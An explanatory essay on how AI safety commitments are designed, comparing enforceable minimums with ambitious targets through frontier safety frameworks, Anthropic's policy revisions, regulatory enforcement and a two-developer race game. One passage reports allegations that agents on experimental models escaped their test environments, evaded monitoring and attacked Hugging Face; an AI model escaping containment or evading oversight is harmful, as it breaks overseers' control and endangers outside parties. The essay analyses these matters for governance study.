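# Minimum requirements or ambitious targets: how to design AI safety commitments

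## What minimum requirements and ambitious targets are

An AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will limit the harm its AI systems could do. Companies promise, for example, to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to guard it against theft, or to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. The two main forms are minimum requirements and ambitious targets. A minimum requirement, or floor, is a level of protection that a company must not fall below, with a consequence if it does. An ambitious target is a public goal beyond current practice that a company works towards and may miss without a formal penalty.

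Researchers and policymakers disagree about which form does more good. Some think a few firmly enforced minimum requirements protect people better than ambitious targets that nobody has to meet. Others think only a demanding public target gets a company to start work it would otherwise postpone, and a third group wants both, kept in separate layers. The choice matters because AI safety currently depends so much on what companies promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, including the oversight of sentencing software in US courts and the EU's AI Act. Rost included the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice, and judged their institutional design the weakest of the six.

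### One safeguard written four ways

One example is the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It identified no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but reported that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

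A company could promise something modest, such as encrypting its model weights and giving only named staff access to them, or something demanding, such as securing the weights against a sustained attack by a foreign intelligence service. It could make either promise with or without a penalty for breaking it.

| | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest** | "We will encrypt the weights of every frontier model and give access only to named staff. If an outside auditor finds a lapse, we will suspend the model and pay a fixed fine." | "We aim to encrypt the weights of every frontier model and to give access only to named staff." |
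| **Demanding** | "We will keep the weights of every frontier model safe from a sustained attack by a foreign intelligence service. If an outside auditor finds a lapse, we will suspend the model and pay a fixed fine." | "We aim to keep the weights of every frontier model safe from a sustained attack by a foreign intelligence service." |

The rows differ in stringency, which is how much a commitment demands. The columns differ in bindingness, which is how serious the consequences are for missing or withdrawing the commitment. People who call a commitment "strong" may mean either, and they often confuse the two by comparing a modest, binding promise with a demanding, voluntary one. Because those promises differ in both ways, if companies keep the encryption rule and miss the intelligence-service goal, an observer cannot tell whether they missed it because the goal was too demanding or because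 there was no penalty. A minimum requirement can also be demanding, as in the demanding, binding version, though that one is very expensive to meet.

Companies' actual promises about protecting model weights span much of this table. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected their wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For models it rates high-risk, Microsoft promises encryption and protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a top security level that would resist concerted, state-supported attempts at theft. Google DeepMind only recommends a similarly high level for models that can fully automate its own research teams, and adds that the whole field must adopt it. Meta limits its protections at the highest risk level to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves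 Meta to decide how much is practicable.

Commitments can be more or less binding, and fines are only one way to make them so. A company that abandons a promise may also lose staff, customers or the trust of regulators. The law can also require a company to follow its own commitments. In the passages that METR reproduces, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the content to them. Such a rule makes commitments more binding while leaving their stringency largely to the company, and it gives the company a reason to write less down.

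### Precision

Precision, the third dimension, is how clearly a commitment specifies what its maker must do. "We will keep our weights secure" is imprecise, because one reader could take it as a demanding promise and another as an empty one. The idea comes from the study of treaties. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal character of an international agreement into obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision, and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply the rules). Each can vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was legally binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations, while the 1975 Helsinki Final Act was fairly precise but explicitly not binding.

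Abbott and colleagues deliberately left stringency out of their scheme, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. They also left out compliance, because including it in the definition would make it impossible to ask whether more highly legalized agreements get more compliance. Likewise, a safety commitment is not binding just because a company keeps it. Bindingness is somewhat broader than their "obligation", since it also covers reputational and commercial consequences. It depends partly on delegation, because breaking a promise has worse consequences for the promiser when somebody else decides whether it has been broken.

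A precise rule can still demand very little. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A sign that reads "drive slowly" may slow them down, while a limit of 55 would not. One of the most precise numbers in any AI company's policy is somewhat like that limit. xAI requires a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent for deployment, as measured by MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone with the test can verify the result, but a model that lies 49 per cent of the time passes. In the version that METR excerpted, Anthropic's security standard required its more dangerous models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, which is harder to meet than xAI's threshold but also harder to check.

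Vagueness matters less when a trusted outsider decides what the words mean. American courts, for example, have applied the Sherman Act's loose ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" for more than a century. Abbott and colleagues observe that most international norms have no such outsider, so the parties interpret the rules themselves, and that some provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. An AI company is in much the same position when it writes and interprets its own policy and judges its own compliance.

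### Duty, aspiration, blame and praise

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) drew an older version of the contrast between minimum requirements and ambitious targets in *The Morality of Law*, first published in 1964. His morality of duty starts from the basic rules without which an ordered society is impossible, while his morality of aspiration starts from excellence and the fullest use of human powers. Fuller borrowed a comparison from Adam Smith, likening duty to the rules of grammar and aspiration to a critic's advice on how to write beautifully. Someone who breaks a duty has done wrong, whereas someone who fails an aspiration has fallen short.

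Blame and praise follow the same division. Societies blame people who fail to meet the minimum conditions of social life but don't honour those who meet them, and at the top of the scale they mostly use praise. Fuller thought it sensible that societies also surround penalties with elaborate procedure and award prizes rather casually. People can recognise a defective performance with fair certainty, but the closer a performance comes to the highest achievement, the fewer people are competent to judge it. The same reasoning applies well to securing model weights. An auditor can check whether a company has encrypted its weights, but the company itself may not know whether they are safe from an intelligence service because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments hold.

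Fuller pictured a single scale with an invisible pointer marking where duty stops and aspiration begins, and he saw much moral argument as a struggle over where the pointer belongs. If it is set too high, duty stifles experiment and spontaneity, and if it is set too low, people can weigh their obligations against private ideals. Van der Burg's *The Morality of Aspiration* gives a medical example of each error. With too many rules, doctors practise defensively for fear of lawsuits, while with too few, a doctor devoted to curing cancer may sacrifice individual patients to research.

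The single scale fits safety commitments less well than it fits doctors, though. On van der Burg's account, moral reasons become weaker, vaguer and more open to personal interpretation as one moves up the scale. In the four versions of the weights promise, these properties vary separately. A company can make a target precise by setting a date, naming the class of attacker and publishing the test it will use, all without promising a penalty. Missing that target would still be a shortcoming rather than wrongdoing.

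Fuller's account of duty also bears on what companies owe when their competitors do less. Fuller thought that duties rest on reciprocity, but only loosely, and reworded the Golden Rule in two ways. In the first version, I will treat you well as soon as you assure me that you will do the same. Fuller called this the language of "cautious and even hostile trade" and thought it destroyed the rule's meaning. In the second, which Fuller thought kept the meaning, I treat you well from the start and am released once it becomes perfectly clear that you don't intend to do the same.

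AI companies use two kinds of clause that make a commitment less binding without changing its stated stringency. A competitor-contingent clause means the commitment takes effect only if other relevant developers make the same promise. An escape clause lets a company suspend a commitment already in force, usually because competitors do not follow it, but the company at least carries out the commitment until then.

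### Frontier safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, put most of their promises about severe risks in a frontier safety framework. This is a published policy for evaluating, monitoring and controlling their most advanced models. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks focus on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or do research autonomously.

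Many frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to put named safeguards in place or delay work if a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice to make and use a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

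An if-then commitment is a minimum requirement that takes effect only once a model reaches a specified capability threshold. It can be very strict yet demand almost nothing of a company on the day it signs, because the most demanding safeguards apply only to a model that does not exist yet. It also depends heavily on measuring capability, since the safeguards won't be triggered if nobody detects that a model has crossed the threshold. These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or was close to one, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

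By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Eleven of the frameworks cover the security of model weights and nine set capability thresholds, but only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had pledged to publish a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul or later but had not done so.

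The oldest framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still made an if-then commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own roadmap and risk reports. The change shows why stringency and bindingness need separate names. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that a high security level on a scale by the research institute RAND became one of those industry-wide recommendations. The level is as demanding as before, but the consequences for Anthropic of not reaching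 it are now smaller.

The effectiveness of the frameworks is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised audits and few outside assessments of whether developers follow them. Unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### Compliance, ratcheting and dismissal

Whether floors or targets work better depends on what "work" means, and the disputes turn on three separate tests.

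Compliance is whether a company does what it promised. A company complies with a minimum requirement by staying above it, and with an ambitious target by reaching it or, failing that, by doing the work and reporting the shortfall honestly. A measure of compliance needs to count withdrawn promises as well as broken ones, because a company that deletes a promise the day before it falls due has technically broken nothing. A compliance rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how demanding the promises were. If one company promises ten safeguards that it already has and keeps all ten, while another promises ten new ones and completes six, the first scores 100 per cent and the second 60 per cent, even though only the second has improved safety.

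Ratcheting is the repeated tightening of a standard, with each new level hard to reverse. A standard that rises on paper but becomes easier to withdraw is not ratcheting. The modest encryption rule could have perfect compliance for ten years and never ratchet, even as attackers improved. The two parts of the definition are also somewhat in tension, because a company that expects every new level to be permanent has a reason to agree to fewer of them.

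To dismiss a demand is to reject it as unrealistic, so that it loses influence whatever its merits. This differs from noncompliance because a company that dismisses a target never tries to meet it, whereas one that misses a target may have spent heavily on reaching it. Rival firms, lawmakers and the engineers who would have to meet a demand can also dismiss it. The demanding, binding version of the weights promise is probably the most likely to be dismissed, since a company that cannot see how to resist an intelligence service has good reason to refuse to risk a fine for failing.

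Dismissal is also the easiest of the three to overlook, because a promise that nobody signed is never recorded as broken. A regulator who looked only at signed promises would always rate the encryption rule above the intelligence-service standard, even if an intelligence service later obtained the weights.

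## The case for enforceable minimums

Supporters of enforceable minimums can accept that securing model weights against an intelligence service would protect people better than encrypting the weights. But they doubt that a company under commercial pressure will keep working towards a very expensive goal that nobody can force it to meet. They would choose a modest rule backed by an auditor and a fine over a demanding promise that the company can drop when money is tight.

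Supporters of enforceable minimums favour them partly because outsiders can check whether a company meets them, whereas they mostly have to take the company's word on its progress towards a distant goal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, describes a case in which the company was checking itself. It alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If these unproven allegations are true,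 an inspector checking the test environment against a written requirement could have found problems before the attack.

A minimum also leaves less room for motivated reasoning. Suppose a company has just paid to train a leading model, a competitor is about to release something similar, and a late safety test gives a worrying result. The people deciding whether the result matters have the most to lose if it does. They could honestly conclude that the test was unrepresentative, or that their model adds little to the risk competitors already create. If someone else enforces a rule the company accepted earlier, those people no longer make the decision when their judgment is least reliable. The company may still be tempted to argue that the rule doesn't apply to this model.

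Finally, without a common minimum, the least careful company can set the pace for the rest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of one of the competing companies, Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks of AI more acute.

### A race between two developers

A simple game shows how two developers can end up in such a race even if neither wants it. Each chooses to be careful or fast and can't control what the other does. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each developer, counting both profit and safety.

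| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A therefore gets 1 more by being fast, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that keeps a promise to be careful while the other goes fast gets 0, the worst result in the table.

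Now suppose a regulator fines any developer that goes fast. The developer weighs the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Since speed is worth 1 more than care, an expected penalty above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the other developer does. A fine of 5 therefore works only if the regulator catches more than a fifth of breaches. If it catches one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5, and speed yields 3.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a fast one, which still beats the 3 and 0 from care. If it catches three in ten, the expected penalty is 1.5, speed yields 2.5 and −0.5, and both developers do better by being careful.

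Real fines have the same problem on a larger scale. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that Florida is seeking civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a company stood to gain $100 million from a breach and the state caught one such breach in five, a court would have to find more than 50,000 violations in each breach caught for the penalties alone to deter the company.

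When the penalty is high enough, neither developer incurs it, and each gets 3. A developer that cares only about its own results therefore has a reason to ask for a rule that binds both it and its competitor.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. He thinks the present race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather be careful together than fast together, so each has something to lose by provoking the other. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A developer gains nothing by holding back to keep such a company cooperative, because the company wouldn't cooperate anyway.

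Suppose instead that B thinks the dangers are exaggerated, and gets 3 when both are fast but only 2 when both are careful. B then gains 2 by choosing speed over care if A is careful, and 3 if A is fast. The expected penalty has to exceed 3 to make care B's better choice in both cases, so a fine of 5 works only if the regulator catches more than 60 per cent of breaches. B also prefers the race to having everyone obey the rule, so it will lobby against the rule.

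Karnofsky's objection is thus strong against voluntary restraint that relies on competitors to reciprocate, but weaker against enforcement, since a penalty doesn't depend on B's goodwill. The problem he raises still makes an adequate penalty harder to design and to get through a legislature.

### Whether a revisable promise is a commitment

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in early 2026, removed what many readers had taken as a promise that the company would pause on its own if it could not keep the risk low. The change started an argument online about whether the earlier versions had committed Anthropic to anything.

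One critic, who had questioned many Anthropic employees about the policy, recalled hearing more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition at any time. On this view, whether Anthropic paused would depend on whether its leaders thought it a good idea at the time, and the company should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions. A defender replied that the policy did set out when Anthropic would pause, and that the possibility of Anthropic later changing the policy was a separate complaint.

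Karnofsky replied that escape clauses had been part of the idea from the start. In earlier writing on if-then commitments, Karnofsky had suggested wording that would release a company if a competitor that ignored the same safeguards came close to building more capable models, and had presented the commitments mainly as a route to regulation. METR's original proposal for such policies had a similar clause, but it required any company that used the clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe. The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said that Anthropic's employees had described much firmer commitments.

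Anthropic's second policy had an escape clause that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. The third version goes further, since Anthropic no longer has to wait for a less careful competitor to reach the threshold first. The existence of escape clauses is therefore better evidence that Karnofsky has been consistent than that the revision was justified.

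Suppose that in the game A promises to be careful until B goes fast. If B believes this, it can no longer expect 4 from going fast, because A will respond and B will soon be getting 1 when it could have had 3. A's promise is close to the wording of the Golden Rule that Fuller preferred. A general right to revise gives B no such reason for restraint, because A may go fast even if B has been careful. But an escape clause works only if A can see what B is doing, and Karnofsky points out that a company can learn very little about its competitors' safeguards or the models they use internally.

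A promise that its maker can revise is still a commitment to the extent that revising it would harm the maker. Anthropic did face hostile coverage and lose trust when it changed its policy, and some critics said that people had based career decisions on the old one, although Karnofsky had seen few specific examples. These consequences were evidently not enough to prevent the change. A company that wanted to make its commitments harder to weaken could promise that any weakening will take effect only after a year's notice, or only with the consent of an outside body.

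### How a voluntary minimum becomes enforceable

A company can let someone else enforce its promise by putting the promise in a contract. A bank that buys access to a model could require the developer to encrypt the weights and to pay damages if it doesn't. The developer could then no longer escape the requirement by editing its website. But the bank could agree to waive the requirement, and people outside the contract usually cannot sue. Contracts therefore protect poorly against a catastrophe, because most of the victims would not be parties to them.

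Governments can also enforce a minimum through procurement, by buying only from developers that meet it. A developer that falls short loses those sales, so the penalty can be large and fairly quick. This approach works only on companies that want government contracts, and a later administration can change the terms.

A legislature can also turn the promise into law, and companies have sometimes made voluntary commitments on that understanding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reported that the commitments, which included having insiders and outsiders try to break the companies' models, would last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" replaced them. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that companies' voluntary practices would serve as a floor for regulation if there was political will. California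 and New York now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Karnofsky wrote in early 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

Regulators can already enforce laws against deceptive practices, without a new statute or the company's agreement. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive conduct in business, and the commission restated its test for deception in a proposed policy on AI in July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a company deceives if it makes a material representation or omission, or follows a practice, that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Even if no law requires a company to encrypt its weights, the commission may have a case if the company falsely tells customers that it does. The law firm Kelley Drye made this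 argument about the White House commitments in a post whose title begins *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*.

### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The commission is now investigating two frontier developers under these powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the inquiry began in the summer of 2026 and that a spokesperson had confirmed the subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages for each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

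The commission next demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from individuals at other, unnamed AI companies, Curi (2026) reported on 26 October in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Such demands help the government gather evidence before possible litigation, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone. But safety assurances can become expensive even before a court rules on them, which adds to the expected penalty for breaking them.

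The inquiry is still a weak substitute for a minimum requirement. A law against deception requires a company's conduct to match its words, and a company can comply by saying less. The commission can also act against unfair practices that involve no broken promise, but it would then have to show that the conduct itself was unfair.

State prosecutors have combined the two approaches. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep adding them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's separate complaint over the Hugging Face attack includes a public nuisance claim, which concerns the danger OpenAI created and does not depend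 on its promises.

### Whether exact promises carry more legal risk

If prosecutors can use a company's promises against it, its lawyers may advise it to make vaguer ones, because exact promises are easier to prove false. If a company says that it encrypts the weights of every frontier model, one unencrypted copy may be enough to disprove the claim, whereas "we take security seriously" is much harder to disprove.

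Vague wording is a less reliable defence than it looks, though. As Kelley Drye explained, the commission considers implied claims as well as express ones, and judges the net impression on an ordinary consumer. It has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, many of them opaque, but most ended in settlements, which clarify the legal limits less than court rulings would. California is also relying on fairly general language. Many of the statements it calls misleading are assurances about robust monitoring and secure testing environments, which contain no numerical target that OpenAI could be shown to have missed.

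Precise promises can also protect a company. If a customer assumed that a company's weights were safe from foreign spies, the company can use its records to show that it promised only encryption and delivered it. This defense is harder for a company that promised "industry-leading security", because it has to argue about what the phrase led people to expect. The riskiest promise is probably one that is precise, demanding and stated as a fact, because the company may well miss it and anyone can tell if it does. Saying "we aim to" lowers the risk, since a failed attempt doesn't make the statement false, but a company that never tried could still have misled people.

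Deception law therefore has a mixed effect on safety commitments. It gives companies a reason to keep their minimums modest and exact, and to phrase anything more demanding as an aspiration. It also has the least effect on promises that customers never see or care about, because a misleading statement has to be material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. For example, a clause about how a developer tests unreleased models could matter a great deal to the public but hardly at all to someone choosing a chatbot.

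### Amodei's call for common minimums

Amodei now wants the law to do what Anthropic decided it could not do alone. In November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for US legislation:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's
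- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems
- pacing the frontier of AI development

Amodei wants the federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under his proposal, states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points.

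The two-developer game helps explain how the principles fit together. Audits and embedded evaluators raise the chance of catching a breach. If they raised it from one in ten to one in two, the fine needed to deter a developer would fall from just over 10 to just over 2. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier proposal from June 2026, would likewise require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* listed the proposal's enforcement powers, including civil penalties for false statements and the authority to block risky models. Blocking a model may deter better than a fixed fine, because the loss from a delay grows with what the company would gain from an early release.

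Anthropic's conduct shows how much less a company will promise voluntarily. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, which the company calls an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

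The gap between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect, based on the game, from a developer that wants everyone to be careful but won't fall behind alone. One would also expect it from a developer that wants to look careful while giving up little. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, meaning a company shapes the rules to suit itself. How Anthropic acts when a specific bill comes to a vote would be better evidence than the essay, particularly if the bill contained the longer wait and a penalty large enough to enforce it.

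## The case for ambitious public targets

Nobody yet forces AI companies to take the most demanding precautions. Supporters of ambitious targets think that, in the meantime, a company will get more safety work done by publicly announcing a difficult goal than by promising only what it already does. Karnofsky made a detailed case for this view in February 2026, when Anthropic published the third version of its RSP.

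Karnofsky was defending his own work. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change a month later and led the redesign. He is also married to Anthropic's president and disclosed in 2023 that he had a financial interest in the company through his spouse. But he describes much that few people outside Anthropic could have seen, and some of it is unflattering. He admits, for instance, that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause.

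### Three goals and no ironclad promise

Karnofsky says he had three goals in mind when he helped to develop RSPs in 2023:

- to create a forcing function, meaning something that makes a company do safety work it would otherwise postpone
- to try out practices that regulators could later require
- to build agreement about how dangerous AI systems are and what would make them safer

A voluntary pause in AI development was not one of the three core goals, and he argues that none of them needs an ironclad promise. A company that has said publicly that a certain kind of model is unsafe without certain safeguards will be embarrassed to build it without them, and its staff will work to avoid that. Lawmakers can learn from companies that use a safeguard whether it is practical, even if those companies have not promised to keep using it. A company that publishes its tests and reasoning also informs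 everyone else, even if it keeps the right to change course.

The argument is strongest for regulation. When it announced the new version of its RSP, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that governments have since begun to require them. However, publishing a framework is one of the easier things a company can do.

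It works less well for the forcing function, because embarrassment is itself a penalty that depends on how firm people thought the promise was. A company that drops a goal it always called provisional has little to be embarrassed about. So a forcing function can work without a legal penalty, but only if the goal is somewhat binding.

### How a rigid promise can backfire

Karnofsky objects to firmer promises mainly because companies know too little about the future to write good ones. Suppose a company promises in 2023 to build a particular defence once its models reach some threshold, and they reach it in 2026. The promise stops the company from skipping the defence if it is still worth building, but if attackers have found a way around it, the company has to put scarce security engineers to work on it anyway.

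He expects bad rules to do harm in several ways. The employees who care most about safety often do much of the compliance work, which takes them away from more important problems. People who find a rule unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. For example, a team might encrypt every copy of the weights but leave the keys where any employee can find them. And if rules are burdensome and achieve little, people may turn against safety policies in general.

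Karnofsky therefore wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but thinks cheap measures will do more good overall, partly because they can spread. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview recorded the previous summer, he argued that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap, practical safeguards that its competitors might adopt.

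Whether a rigid promise does more harm than good depends on how much one trusts the company to choose well without it. Suppose a rule has a 70 per cent chance of still being right when it applies, and the company would make the right choice 90 per cent of the time without it. If the two chances are independent, the rule prevents a mistake 7 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.1) and causes one 27 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.9). If commercial pressure meant the company would choose correctly only 30 per cent of the time, the same rule would prevent a mistake 49 per cent of the time and cause one 9 per cent of the time.

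If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a rule is worth having whenever it is more likely to be right than the company's later judgment. Karnofsky has mostly argued that rules are likely to be wrong, while supporters of minimums have mostly argued that companies are. But the mistakes may not be equally serious. Wasting a year of engineers' time is much less serious than skipping a safeguard that would have prevented a catastrophe. Karnofsky would answer that some rules could force a much worse mistake, such as a pause that lets less careful companies take the lead.

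In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust." The new policy often asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and he expects Anthropic to judge its own arguments. He adds that even readers who trust Anthropic to do this may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. He also sees a problem with having a government judge instead, since a government with an arbitrary veto over new models could use it as leverage for other purposes.

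### Three cases from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's old policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. Karnofsky describes one success, one mixed result and one failure in meeting these levels.

The success was in stopping people from using Anthropic's models to help make chemical or biological weapons. The third level required strong defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic built classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and activated the third level's protections in May 2025. Karnofsky says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the RSP.

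Besides the team that built the classifiers, other teams had to fit them into Anthropic's products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who should be exempt. Partner companies that sell access to the models had to run them too. The teams had different managers and priorities, and some of their members had their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, only some people would have made the work a priority, and the defences would have been weak. He is unsure whether the defences were worth the effort.

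This is good evidence that a public goal can help coordinate a large company, but weaker evidence for a target without a penalty. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had hoped the old policy would make staff treat safeguards as "requirements for launching (and training) new models". The classifiers therefore succeeded under a stricter rule than the one Karnofsky now defends. He replies that employees never put the safety goals above everything else, and that most of their motivation came from knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed the goal. He accepts that it is an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful.

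Amodei has also given a different reason for the same safeguards. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards because of worrying results in trials and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. Both explanations could be true, but if the danger alone would have persuaded Anthropic to act, the policy deserves less of the credit.

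The results were mixed for information security. The third level led Anthropic to expand its security work, including by limiting how much data can leave its systems at once, which makes it harder to copy very large files such as model weights. Karnofsky thinks the expansion was good and the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from the many small, unglamorous improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

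Anthropic's employees also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, which made it less ambitious, and Anthropic probably met that version without the new limits. Clearer wording might have prevented some of this trouble, however binding the standard was.

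Preparation for the fourth and fifth levels failed. People generally understood these levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's announcement cites a RAND report that calls the highest security level on its scale "currently not possible".

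According to Karnofsky, work on the third level lost its urgency. Staff could either put a lot of effort into ideas that would probably fail, or improve gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the requirements soon. He also felt pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, because admitting that they had would have had such serious consequences.

The goals may have failed partly because they were vague. Anthropic says it deliberately left the fourth level and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. A team can't plan towards an unwritten standard, however easy it was meant to be. Anthropic also says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This admission supports Karnofsky's case against rigid promises, because a company that can't meet its own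 rule will be tempted to redefine it.

### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a good public goal should be ambitious enough that the company has to do more than it would have done anyway, but achievable enough that staff can see a way to reach it. It should also be robustly beneficial, meaning that reaching it will still look like a good use of effort if circumstances change. Very strong defences against jailbreaks on a few topics might fail this last condition if moderate defences on many topics would do more good.

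The old requirements were based instead on what it would take to keep the risk low. Karnofsky helped set them that way and has explained why. He assumed companies would refuse anything they couldn't do, and that some goals that looked impossible might become possible as the technology changed. He also thought it would be useful for everyone to agree on what was desirable, even if nobody knew how to achieve it. He did not expect people to treat the results as hard commitments that would be very difficult to revise.

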